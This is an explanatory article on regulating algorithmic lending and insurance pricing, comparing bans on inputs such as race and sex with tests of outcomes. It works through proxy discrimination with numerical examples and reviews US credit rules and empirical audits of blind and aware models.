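# Regulating What an AI System May Condition On and Regulating What It Does

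## What is the difference between limiting an AI's inputs and judging its outcomes?

Banks, insurers, employers and advertisers use statistical models to decide whom to accept, what to charge and whom to show ads to. Laws on discrimination and privacy restrict those decisions in two main ways, and many legal systems use both. An input rule limits what information a decision system may collect, hold or use, such as a law that forbids a lender to ask about race. An outcome rule judges the system by the decisions, prices or disparities it produces. For example, a law may let a court examine why a lender refuses Black applicants more often than white ones, regardless of what the lender knew about their race.

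Regulators have shifted between the two approaches in both directions. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) describes older insurance regulation as listing variables that insurers could not use, and newer regulation as testing what their models produce. US federal credit regulation went the other way in 2026, when the responsible agency dropped its main outcome rule. The technical problem underlying the dispute is that a model with enough other information about a person can often infer the fact that the law withheld.

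### One loan decision

Suppose a woman in the United States applies online for a car loan. The lender's software collects her income, debts, job and address, and gets her repayment history from a credit bureau. A model uses these facts to estimate the chance that she will default, meaning fail to repay. The software compares the estimate with a cut-off, approves or refuses the loan, and sets the interest rate.

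The law can limit what a lender asks on an application form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, known as Regulation B. One of them, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars a lender, with some exceptions, from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

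A limit on inputs can also apply when the model runs. A separate provision of Regulation B, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), forbids a lender to consider those same characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. This ban applies even if the lender did not ask about them. For example, a lender's form may include an optional title such as Ms. or Mr., which gives a good indication of the applicant's sex, but the lender may not use that information in the credit decision.

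The last place is the result, meaning the approval or refusal and the rate. A regulator can usually learn very little from a single result. A lender can break an input rule with one loan by feeding a forbidden fact into the model, but a disparity exists only across many loans, so someone has to gather the decisions, sort the applicants into groups and compare their results.

### How the model reaches its estimate

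Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, explains the method with a parole board that wants to predict reconviction, and the same steps apply to a lender. The lender starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are facts available at the time of the application, and a label, which is whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm searches these records for a formula, called the model, that predicts the labels from the features with as few errors as possible. For a new applicant, the lender has the features but not the label, so it uses the model to estimate the label.

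Nobody has to tell the algorithm which features matter, or why. If past borrowers with a recent missed payment defaulted more often, the model will tend to give a new applicant with a missed payment a higher estimated risk of default. If default rates differed between postcodes, an applicant's postcode can also raise or lower the estimate, whether or not living there has anything to do with repaying a loan.

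A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids a firm to base certain decisions. A blind model does not receive the protected attribute, while an aware model receives it or an estimate of it. Tschantz mentions, but sets aside, an intermediate case in which the algorithm has the attribute during training but the finished model does not receive it for new applicants. A ban on using the attribute therefore has to specify whether it covers training, live decisions or both.

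A proxy is a permitted piece of information that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. The usual example is postcode as a proxy for race, since many American neighbourhoods remain segregated. Tschantz distinguishes two senses of the word. "Postcode is a proxy for race" can mean that someone could guess race from postcode, or that a particular model relies on postcode in place of race. The first sense is proxy capacity, which is how well someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from a permitted feature or set of features. Several features that each reveal little about the attribute may have high capacity together. A feature can also have high capacity without affecting the model's decisions.

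### Two legal theories of discrimination

US law has a separate theory of discrimination for each approach. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, either directly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. Courts assess disparate impact claims in three steps, considering both the firm's business reasons and the available alternatives. European and Australian law similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination.

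The difference has recently begun to matter in practice for the woman with the car loan. From 1977, Regulation B contained an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The CFPB removed the test in a final rule of 22 April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), and stated that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The rule still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only where the lender designed or applied them to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the restrictions on what a lender may ask did not change. It adds that disparate impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other credit under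 some state laws.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and at least two lawsuits challenge it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one of them on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless a court sets the rule aside or rejects the agency's reading of the Act, a car loan applicant who suspects a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent will mostly have to rely on state law.

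### Six kinds of rule

Legislators have more than two options. The main ones, in the order in which they touch a decision, are these:

1. A ban on collection keeps the firm from obtaining the information. Regulation B's bar on asking a loan applicant's race is an example.
2. A ban on use lets the firm hold the information but not decide with it. Since 21 December 2012 insurers in the European Union may not use sex to set an individual's premium, as Xin and Huang (2024) recount in *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*.
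3. A ban on proxies extends the prohibition to stand-ins. At least four US states prohibit or severely restrict the use of drivers' education and occupation in car insurance pricing, according to Xin and Huang.
4. A duty to test obliges the firm to measure what its model does. A Colorado law of 2021 requires insurers that use external data to test for unfair discrimination, even if they never used a protected attribute, as Huang and Xin explain in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*.
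5. A limit on disparities sets how far results may differ. Under the US Affordable Care Act, a health insurer may charge older customers no more than three times what it charges a 21-year-old on account of age.
6. A direct limit on the decision fixes the result, or part of it. Australian private health insurers must set premiums without regard to age, health or past claims, an arrangement called community rating that Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025) describe in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*.

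Bans on collection, use and proxies are input rules, while duties to test, limits on disparities and direct limits are outcome rules. The boundary is sometimes blurry. The American health insurer must know its customers' ages to apply the cap, so that outcome rule depends on a calculation that uses age. Community rating could also be seen as a very broad ban on use, because an insurer that must charge everyone the same has no pricing decision for the withheld facts to influence.

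### What the rule is supposed to prevent

People who disagree about input rules are often worried about different harms. There are at least four, and a rule that reduces one may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

One harm is being judged by a group trait. A careful young man may object to paying a young man's premium even if young men as a group have more accidents. The European Court of Justice gave this objection great weight in 2011, when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women differently where accurate statistics supported the difference. A ban on using the trait removes the direct form of this harm. It is much less clear whether the harm is gone when a model that isn't given a person's sex infers something close to it from their job and car.

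Unequal results between groups are a separate complaint, and they can arise even when a system uses no protected attributes. Under the four-fifths rule, a rough test from the 1978 US employment guidelines, regulators presume adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. If a lending model with no access to applicants' sex approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio would be 75%, and a regulator who applied the rule to lending would want an explanation. Excluding protected characteristics can even be counterproductive for reducing such gaps. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) simulated algorithmic pricing on mortgage data and found that including these characteristics can reduce disparities.

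Another harm is inaccurate treatment of individuals, as when a model scores a safe borrower as risky or a low-risk driver pays a high-risk price. Actuaries tend to focus on this harm. Under a principle of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the US professional body, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the expected costs of the individual risk. By that standard, banning the use of an input can itself cause harm. Boonen and colleagues warn that unisex tables in life and health insurance may hide real differences in risk. Outcome rules can also reduce accuracy, since equal average premiums for groups with unequal claims mean that some customers subsidise others. But some profitable practices also conflict with the principle. In 2014 Maryland banned price optimisation, in which an insurer adjusts premiums to a customer's sensitivity to price, so that two people with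 the same risk can pay different amounts.

The remaining harm, intrusion into private life, does not depend on the decision. Regulation B forbids lenders from asking about birth control, plans to have children or the ability to bear them, though they may ask about the number and ages of an applicant's dependents if they do so without regard to sex or marital status. A woman who has had to discuss contraception with a loan officer has suffered the intrusion even if the bank then approves her loan at the best rate and approves men and women equally often. No outcome rule of the kinds listed above prevents that intrusion. But a ban on questions would not stop a lender from guessing her plans from her shopping records.

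### The case for each approach

Input rules are simple to state, and a firm can check its compliance before it makes a single decision. Automation makes compliance easier to verify, because an inspector can read a model's list of features and confirm that race is not on it, whereas nobody can prove that a loan officer who met an applicant ignored the applicant's race. Input rules also treat every firm alike, and they require no statistics on groups and no agreement about how much disparity is too much. Many people also value the principle behind them, that lenders have no business considering certain facts about a person. The main objection, which Gillis's article "The Input Fallacy" is named for, is that a flexible model may still take race into account when race is left off the list, because so many other features correlate with it.

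Outcome rules address the result people experience. An applicant who is refused a loan is no better off because the model had no access to her protected traits. Outcome rules also work for complex models, since a regulator can compare approvals and prices across groups without understanding how the model arrived at them. And because a finished model can process any applicant it is given, a firm or regulator can run it on a test population before it is used on the public, which nobody could do with human loan officers. However, outcome rules require harder judgements about which disparities count, how large they may be and what justifies them.

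Outcome rules also need data that input rules may have kept out of the lender's files. Comparing approval rates by race requires knowing the applicants' race, and Regulation B makes exceptions that allow lenders to collect it. Home-loan lenders must ask for ethnicity, race and sex for monitoring, and if an applicant declines to answer, the CFPB generally has them record what they can from appearance or surname. Other lenders may ask as part of a formal self-test if they tell applicants that answering is optional. Outside such exceptions, the tester has to use imputed group membership, an estimate of a person's race or sex from name and address. These estimates are sometimes wrong, and Huang and Hooker (2026) note in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that using estimated instead of recorded race biases the measured disparity.

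## Why does a model act on a characteristic it was never shown?

Suppose a health insurer may not use sex in its prices but may ask customers whether they smoke. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, work through such a case with invented figures. If each unit of cover is one customer, the insurer's past records look like this:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
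|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims from 133 customers | 4 claims from 24 | 36 claims from 157 |
| Non-smokers | 28 claims from 131 | 48 claims from 301 | 76 claims from 432 |

An insurer that ignores sex uses only the last column. It predicts 36/157, or 0.229 claims, for a smoker and 76/432, or 0.176, for a non-smoker, so smokers appear to make 5.3 more claims per 100 customers. But the difference is only 2.7 claims per 100 among women and 0.7 among men. The overall difference is larger because 85% of the smokers are women, compared with 30% of the non-smokers, and women in these records claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. A smoker's price therefore includes an extra charge for probably being a woman, even though the insurer never looked at anyone's sex.

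### The formula for a blind prediction

Lindholm and colleagues write this effect as a formula. Let Y be the quantity the model predicts, such as the cost of a customer's claims. Let X be everything the model may know about the customer, and let d be a group the customer might belong to. Then:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, d] × P(d | X), added up over all groups d

E means an average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". E[Y | X], on the left-hand side, is the blind prediction, which is the average cost among people with the same permitted facts. E[Y | X, d], on the right, is the aware prediction, which is the average cost among those of them who belong to group d. P(d | X) is the proportion of people with those facts who belong to group d.

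For the smokers, the formula gives (32/133 × 133/157) + (4/24 × 24/157). The 133s and the 24s cancel, leaving 36/157, which is the blind figure. The same cancelling happens in any dataset, because splitting people into groups and recombining them in the right proportions cannot change their overall average. This is the law of total expectation, and *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) derives the formula from it in one step.

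A blind model's price is therefore a weighted average of the prices an aware model would set for each group, with weights that depend on the customer's other features. Each weight, P(d | X), works like a guess about the customer's group, although the model doesn't have to compute it. The formula describes the most accurate prediction possible from X, which real models only approximate. A flexible model trained on plenty of data will usually come closer than a crude model trained on little data, which may miss many of the links between X and the group.

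### A worked example

The smoking example mixes the effect of the group with that of smoking itself, which also raises claims slightly. The group's effect is easier to see with a feature that has no influence on cost.

Suppose an insurer covers two groups of equal size. Members of group A cost it 100 on average, and members of group B cost it 200. The insurer may not use group membership, but it knows who subscribes to a certain magazine. The subscribers include 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Reading the magazine does not affect anyone's costs.

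Of every 100 subscribers, 20 are in group A and 80 are in group B, so their average cost is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180. Among non-subscribers the proportions are reversed and the average is 120. These two averages are the blind prices. One in five members of group A subscribes, so the group pays an average of 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 120 = 132. Group B pays an average of 168 because four in five of its members subscribe.

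An aware model would have charged the groups 100 and 200, a gap of 100. With no information about anyone, the insurer would have charged everybody 150. A model whose only feature is the magazine subscription leaves a gap of 36. Banning the use of the group therefore removes almost two thirds of the gap, and the rest remains because the model uses an irrelevant subscription.

Now add a second feature of the same strength, which is independent of the first within each group. Having both features is 16 times as common in group B as in group A (64% against 4%), so 94% of the people who have both belong to group B, and their price is 194. People with one of the two pay 150 and people with neither pay 106. The gap between the group averages rises to about 53. Further features of the same kind bring it closer to 100:

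| Number of features | Average price, group A | Average price, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 132 | 168 | 36 |
| 2 | 123.5 | 176.5 | 53 |
| 3 | 117 | 183 | 66 |
| 5 | 109.5 | 190.5 | 81 |
| 10 | 102.5 | 197.5 | 95 |

These features are strong, but weak features also work if there are enough of them. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visiting Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is poor evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many similar clues. In the two-group example, a feature found in 45% of group A and 55% of group B would alone leave a gap of only 1. A hundred independent features of that strength would leave a gap of about 55. Real features overlap, so a hundred of them usually carry less information, but a lender or advertiser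 may have thousands. The chapter concludes that the protected attribute is generally redundant in large sets of features, and a model trained without it will be essentially equivalent to one trained with it.

A blind model is also less likely to identify members of a small minority from a given set of features than members of a group that makes up half the population. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) uses Bayes' rule, in which the odds that someone belongs to a group equal the odds before seeing the feature, multiplied by how many times as common the feature is inside the group as outside it. The magazine is four times as common in group B, so with equal groups the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If group B were only 3% of the customers, the same subscription would raise the probability to just 11%, and the blind price for subscribers would be 111, compared with an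 average of 103 for all customers. To be 95% sure of someone's membership, the insurer would need evidence about 614 times as common inside the small group as outside it, compared with 19 times for equal groups.

### Nobody has to intend it

The insurer in the example does not need to know that group B exists. It looks up what past subscribers cost, gets an average of 180, and charges new subscribers that amount. A learning algorithm does much the same with many features at once. If people in one group cost more, the algorithm reduces its errors by giving weight to features that indicate membership in that group.

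In redlining, the usual American example of past proxy discrimination, banks and insurers in the mid-twentieth century refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, say that this was deliberate and that many firms used geography to reach the same result after laws forbade the use of race. They argue that AI can lead firms to discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that this is "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden trait carries predictive information that the permitted data cannot capture more directly.

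That condition limits the claim considerably, because if an employer's data already measure what matters for a job, a forbidden trait that was only a rough sign of it does not improve the prediction. Prince and Schwarcz see the highest risk where the trait itself causes the outcome, as with genetic conditions and health costs.

The firm may also be unable to tell that this is happening. Its model may be too complex for staff to see which features drive the price, or they may see that a feature predicts claims without knowing why. Removing the obvious proxies doesn't solve this, according to Prince and Schwarcz, because the algorithm then finds less intuitive ones. *Classification* describes a fictitious start-up that predicts people's income from their DNA. DNA reveals ancestry, which correlates with income in countries such as the United States, so the model would be using ancestry without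 anyone having programmed it to. Deleting a few genetic markers would not help much, because information about ancestry is spread across the genome.

### What a feature contributes

Two features can be equally correlated with a group yet play very different roles in a model. Lindholm and colleagues compare native language with diabetes. Where only members of one race speak a certain language, an insurer that prices by native language is pricing almost entirely by race. If it knew each customer's race, native language would add almost nothing to its predictions.

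Diabetes is harder to deal with because it raises health costs directly and is also more common in some ethnic groups. An insurer that drops it loses medical information, but if a blind model keeps it, the weight on diabetes can include part of any cost difference between ethnic groups as well as the cost of the illness. Smoking worked the same way in the first table, where the blind model gave it a weight of 5.3 claims per 100, though its effect was 2.7 among women and 0.7 among men. Lindholm and colleagues prefer to keep such features and correct their weights, using a "discrimination-free price" that replaces P(d | X) with the same group weights for every customer.

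A feature can also be a proxy for one protected trait while being merely correlated with another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than others to have a family history of these cancers. If each applicant's genetic risk were added to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims. If race were added instead, membership would predict claims as well as before, provided that factors like income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer is using a proxy for genetic information but probably not for race, even if Black customers pay more as a result.

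Sometimes a single feature reveals the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions names on a CV, which can reveal gender. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) use the term "complex proxy" for a set of features that reveals the group only in combination. Their example is a school that admitted only boys until a certain year and then became co-educational. Knowing only that a person attended the school, which now has many female graduates, or only that they are above a certain age, is little help in inferring their sex. But anyone who attended the school and is above that age must be a man.

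Suppose, as an artificial example, that half of each group has feature X and half has feature Y, but members of group A always have both or neither, while members of group B have exactly one. Either feature alone carries no information about the group, so a model with only one of them would charge everyone 150. A flexible model with both could separate the groups perfectly and charge 100 and 200. A formula that just adds points for each feature would miss the pattern, and someone checking the features one at a time would pass both as harmless.

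Even simple proxies can be easy to overlook. Weerts and colleagues examined a research dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that records each person's relationship to the householder. Two of the values for this variable, "husband" and "wife", reveal sex almost perfectly. Yet the whole variable scored only 0.27 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, because averaging over all the categories obscures the strong association for these two. A model can still make full use of them for the people they describe.

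### When leaving out the attribute is enough

The formula also shows when a blind model does not have this problem. In one case, group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the model knows X, so E[Y | X, d] is the same for every group and the weights make no difference. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of car insurance with telematics, meaning data from a device that records how someone drives. If men and women who drive the same way have the same expected claims, an insurer with good enough driving data gains nothing by guessing a driver's sex.

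If X carries no information about the group, P(d | X) is the same for every customer, and the blind price reflects only the overall mix of groups. In the magazine example, this would happen if equal shares of both groups subscribed, and everyone would pay 150. A few carefully chosen features might come close to this in practice, but a browsing history or a detailed credit file probably won't.

The problem therefore arises only if there are customers whose features reveal something about their group and whose group would change the prediction. For a characteristic with only two groups, the 2024 paper shows that the presence of such customers is also enough to affect prices.

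A strong correlation between a permitted feature and a protected characteristic is not sufficient evidence of a problem. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two permitted features, whose correlations with the protected characteristic are 0.1 and 0.9. Expected claims depend only on the first feature. The second would allow a very good guess about the protected characteristic, but that guess doesn't help predict claims, so prices are the same whether or not the model uses the characteristic.

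Groups can still pay different amounts in such a case. *What is fair?* includes an example in which expected claims depend only on age, but the insurer's male customers are ten years older on average than its female customers. Adding sex to the model would not improve its predictions. A man and a woman of the same age pay the same price, but men pay more on average. Someone who objects to unequal average prices would still have a complaint, even though no one is judged by sex.

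To find out whether it is in one of these safe cases, a firm has to compare outcomes for people with similar features in different groups. To do this, it needs recorded or estimated data on group membership for at least a sample of its customers.

### Errors in both directions

Leaving out the attribute in the magazine example means that group A costs 100 and pays 132, while group B costs 200 and pays 168. The insurer collects the right total, but it overcharges group A by 32 and undercharges group B by 32. Those two errors account for the entire drop in the price gap between the groups, from 100 under the aware model to 36. With ten features, the errors shrink to 2.5 each, but the ban then hardly changes the prices. So in this example, a ban on using the group can change group prices substantially only by making the predictions worse for each group.

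The smoking table shows the same pattern. Women account for 53.6% of the claims but would pay 47.8% of the total under blind prices, so they gain as a group, even though the price for smokers includes a charge for probably being female. Male smokers lose the most, paying about 38% more than their claims cost.

Withholding a characteristic from a model can make it much less accurate. In a simulated health insurance portfolio from *What is fair?*, women aged 20 to 40 have higher costs because of possible pregnancies, and men have somewhat lower costs at every age. The average squared error is 100 for a model given age and sex, all of it due to chance, and 197 for a model given only age. At age 30, the expected cost is 50 for a woman and 20 for a man. Since about 73% of the 30-year-old customers are women, the model given only age sets a price of about 42, which is a little too low for the women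 and more than twice the expected cost for the men.

But the loss may also be negligible. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) argues that a model built without protected attributes need not be less accurate, and that leaving them out can make its results fairer. This is compatible with the formula, because the blind and aware predictions are close whenever the group adds little information about the outcome beyond X, or whenever the group can be inferred almost completely from X. A test of accuracy can't distinguish a model that doesn't need the group from one that has recovered it from X.

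Whether a disadvantaged group gains or loses from blindness also depends on the data. In the magazine example, the high-cost group gained because the model underestimated its members' costs. But suppose members of a minority repay loans more reliably than other applicants with the same credit file. A blind model would then overstate their risk, and a lender that knew their group could justify offering them better rates. The next section describes research that measured errors of this kind at a real lender.

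A blind model can also get the effect of a permitted feature wrong in either direction. It exaggerated the effect of smoking in the first table because most smokers were women, who claimed more. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the opposite happens if women smoke less than men. For example, if the four claim rates in the table stay the same but women make up 15% of smokers and 70% of non-smokers, the blind model predicts 0.178 claims for a smoker and 0.197 for a non-smoker. The insurer would then charge smokers less, even though smoking still raises claims within each sex.

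## What happened in lending when race and sex were kept out of the model?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act limits what a lending model may use. Its forbidden grounds include race, sex, marital status, age and receiving income from public assistance. Regulation B also generally stops lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about race or sex, so a firm that makes personal loans has to build its model without that information and usually has no records for checking how the model treats each group.

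Gillis points out that the Act bans pricing by sex even if sex helps predict default. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it if applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as younger ones. Gillis doubts that a lender could show this for a machine learning model, since nobody fixes the weights in advance and the weight on age is not a stable measure of what age contributes.

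Lenders also defend their models on the grounds that race and sex are not inputs. In 2019 an Apple Card customer complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". That reply addresses what the algorithms use, but a model without gender as an input may still give women lower limits than men who are equally likely to repay.

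The ban on using race and sex dates from a time when loan officers met applicants in person and decided largely at their own discretion. Replacing those officers with software seems to have helped. In *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, Morse and Pence (2020) cite research by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, who found that the gap in interest rates between white borrowers and Black or Latino borrowers was smaller at algorithmic lenders than at conventional ones. They also found no racial disparity in the algorithmic lenders' mortgage rejections. Because this research compares software with people, it doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, which researchers can measure only by comparing models that receive different information.

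### Removing inputs from a simulated lender

Gillis excluded race and sex from the model of a hypothetical mortgage lender, using a method from Gillis and Spiess's *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019). The data are Boston-area mortgage applications from 1990, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston supplemented with a survey on finances, employment and property. The dataset has about 3,000 applications with around 40 variables each, including race, sex, age and marital status.

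The data do not show who repaid, so Gillis had to simulate the defaults. Gillis first built a formula that used about fifty characteristics, excluding race and ethnicity, to predict whether the original lender approved an application. Gillis then rescaled the results so that the default rate among approved applicants matched a published figure. This gave every applicant a probability of default, and a random draw decided whether they defaulted.

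The hypothetical lender trained a random forest on 2,000 of these applicants and tested it on another 2,000. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers by a series of questions, such as whether their debts exceed a certain share of their income. The lender charges borrowers more if their predicted risk is higher.

When the model used every available variable except race, minority applicants still had a higher median predicted risk than white applicants. Gillis then removed the ten variables most strongly correlated with race as well. This narrowed the gap between the medians but did not close it. Part of the narrowing occurred because the model had less information, which pulls all predictions towards the average.

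In another test, the lender could use only a few traditional variables, such as income, the ratio of debt to income and the characteristics of the loan. The predictions again bunched together, and they were less accurate than with the full set of variables. Gillis warns that such a short list could hurt people with little credit history. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had a record that a common scoring model could not score. A lender allowed to look only at credit scores has to turn these people away, but one that can also look at rent payments may find that many of them are good risks.

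Gillis also tested how well the permitted variables predict an applicant's age, marital status and race. They predicted whether an applicant was older than the area's median age with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84, and whether the applicant was married with an AUC of 0.9, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also predicted whether an applicant was Black more accurately than postcode did. These were mostly conventional mortgage variables, and lenders that buy data on shopping or phone use could probably predict these traits more accurately.

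The simulation can't show that the random forest reconstructed race and priced by it. The formula behind the defaults left race out, so two applicants who match on all its characteristics have the same chance of default whatever their race. If a model has all those characteristics, guessing race won't improve its predictions. The gap can arise simply because white and minority applicants differed in their debts, credit histories and other characteristics that affect the simulated defaults. Removing variables could make race useful as a stand-in for the missing information, but the results don't separate that effect from the ordinary differences between applicants.

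The formula was fitted to lenders' decisions in 1990. If those lenders were harsher on minority applicants, some of that harshness may have entered the simulated defaults through characteristics correlated with race.

### When withholding race widens the gap

Gillis and Spiess argue that restricting inputs can even increase price gaps. Gillis illustrates this with a separate, invented case in which ability is equally common among white and minority borrowers, and people with high ability default less. The lender can't observe ability but knows who went to college, and minority applicants face discrimination in college admissions.

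Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose half of each group has high ability and a 5% risk of default, while the other half has a 15% risk. All high-ability white people go to college, but only half of high-ability minority members do. Nobody else goes. If the groups are the same size, a model that doesn't use race predicts a 5% risk for graduates and 13% for everyone else. The average prediction is then 9% for white borrowers and 11% for minority borrowers, although 10% of each group defaults.

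A model that uses race can give less weight to the lack of a degree for minority borrowers. It predicts a risk of 11.7% for minority borrowers without a degree and 15% for white borrowers without one, and both groups average 10%. In this example, banning the use of race creates a gap between groups with the same average risk. This result depends entirely on the assumption about college admissions, and Gillis does not claim that including race always reduces disparities.

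### A gap can grow without any guess about race

Machine learning models differ from older scoring formulas in two ways that are easy to confuse. They are better at inferring a withheld characteristic, such as race, from the others, and they are more flexible, so they can fit nonlinear relationships. This flexibility can widen a racial gap even when the model does not infer race.

Suppose a lender has 120 past borrowers in two groups of equal size. It knows only whether each has a low, middle or high credit score, and at each level members of both groups default equally often:

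| Credit score | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B | Actual default rate | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 16% | 14% |
| Middle | 25 | 15 | 4% | 8% |
| High | 25 | 15 | 4% | 2% |

A straight line can't fit the steep rise in risk at low scores, so it understates the risk there. It predicts an average default rate of 6.5% for group A and 9.5% for group B. A flexible model gets all three levels right and predicts 6% for group A and 10% for group B. The gap grows from 3 points to 4. Group membership does not contribute to the increase, because it does not help predict default once the score is known.

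In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on real US mortgages to try to separate the effect of a more flexible model from the effect of inferring race. They predicted default with traditional statistical models and with machine learning. They measured the gain from knowing race by adding it to a traditional model, and the gain from flexibility by moving from a traditional model to machine learning. According to Gillis's summary, they predicted that machine learning would give more borrowers access to credit and slightly narrow the gap in acceptance rates between racial and ethnic groups, but would widen the gap in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. They attribute the increased disparity mainly to flexibility and less to inference of race.

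This substantially limits the argument of the previous section. A blind model can infer race and act on it, but a growing racial gap is not enough to show that it does. In the table, a regulator searching for proxies could find only a credit score that predicts default equally well for everyone. Banning the score would close the gap, but it would leave the lender with no information about who is likely to repay.

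### An audit of 79,251 real loans

Few researchers have been able to see both a lender's full data and what its borrowers later repaid. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses both, from a large US online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. The platform's software makes all approval and pricing decisions, using a model that receives neither race nor sex. The main analysis covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. For each loan, the data include the interest rate, the monthly repayments and the proprietary variables the platform used to assess risk.

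The platform imputed race and sex from names and addresses, which gave each borrower a probability of belonging to each group.

The audit's main test compares the internal rate of return on loans to different groups, which is the annual rate a lender earned on the money it lent, after losses from default. If a lender judges risk correctly and charges accordingly, each group's loans should earn about the same return, even if one group defaults more often. When one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

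| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

By the standard of equal prices for equal risk, Black borrowers and men got relatively good terms and women got relatively bad ones. The interest rates alone don't show this. Black borrowers paid 0.8 points more than white borrowers, but they defaulted more often than their rates allowed for. Hispanic borrowers paid slightly more than Black borrowers, although they defaulted less. Women paid almost as much as men despite a clearly lower default rate, so the lender earned more from them.

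### Where the blind model went wrong

The researchers suspected that the platform's model misjudged risk for some groups, but they could not check this directly because the platform withheld its risk scores. Instead, they trained their own blind model on the same proprietary variables and checked its calibration, meaning whether its predicted default rates matched the actual ones within each group. The model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. It noticeably underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

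The platform's own pricing also showed evidence of the same errors. A lender that judges risk correctly should see similar default rates among borrowers who pay the same interest rate. But at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

Coots and colleagues then trained an aware model, which also received the estimated probabilities of race and sex. Its predictions matched the actual default rates in every group. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the blind model, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that race and sex made no difference. AUC measures how well a model ranks all borrowers by risk, and two models can rank them about equally well even if one consistently overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another.

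The result also casts some doubt on the idea that a blind model with enough data becomes equivalent to an aware one. If the platform's variables had fully revealed race and sex, the blind model could have made the same corrections as the aware one. It evidently had not recovered everything in the estimates, though it may have inferred some of it. The audit did not measure how much.

Nobody knows exactly why the errors arose. As one possibility, Coots and colleagues suggest that two borrowers with the same income and credit history may differ in whether relatives or friends can help them through a bad month. If such help is more common in one group, a model without information on it will misjudge both groups. The errors do not mean that the platform built its model carelessly. Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores similarly understated the risk of Black borrowers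 and overstated the risk of women who borrow in the subprime market.

### What an aware model would change

The researchers also simulated what would happen if the platform switched to the aware model:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | about −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | about +1 point | almost none |
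| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | almost none |

Withholding race therefore helped Black applicants, who would have got fewer and more expensive loans from a model that included race. Withholding sex hurt women, mainly by keeping some from getting a loan. For a Black woman, the two errors could partly offset each other.

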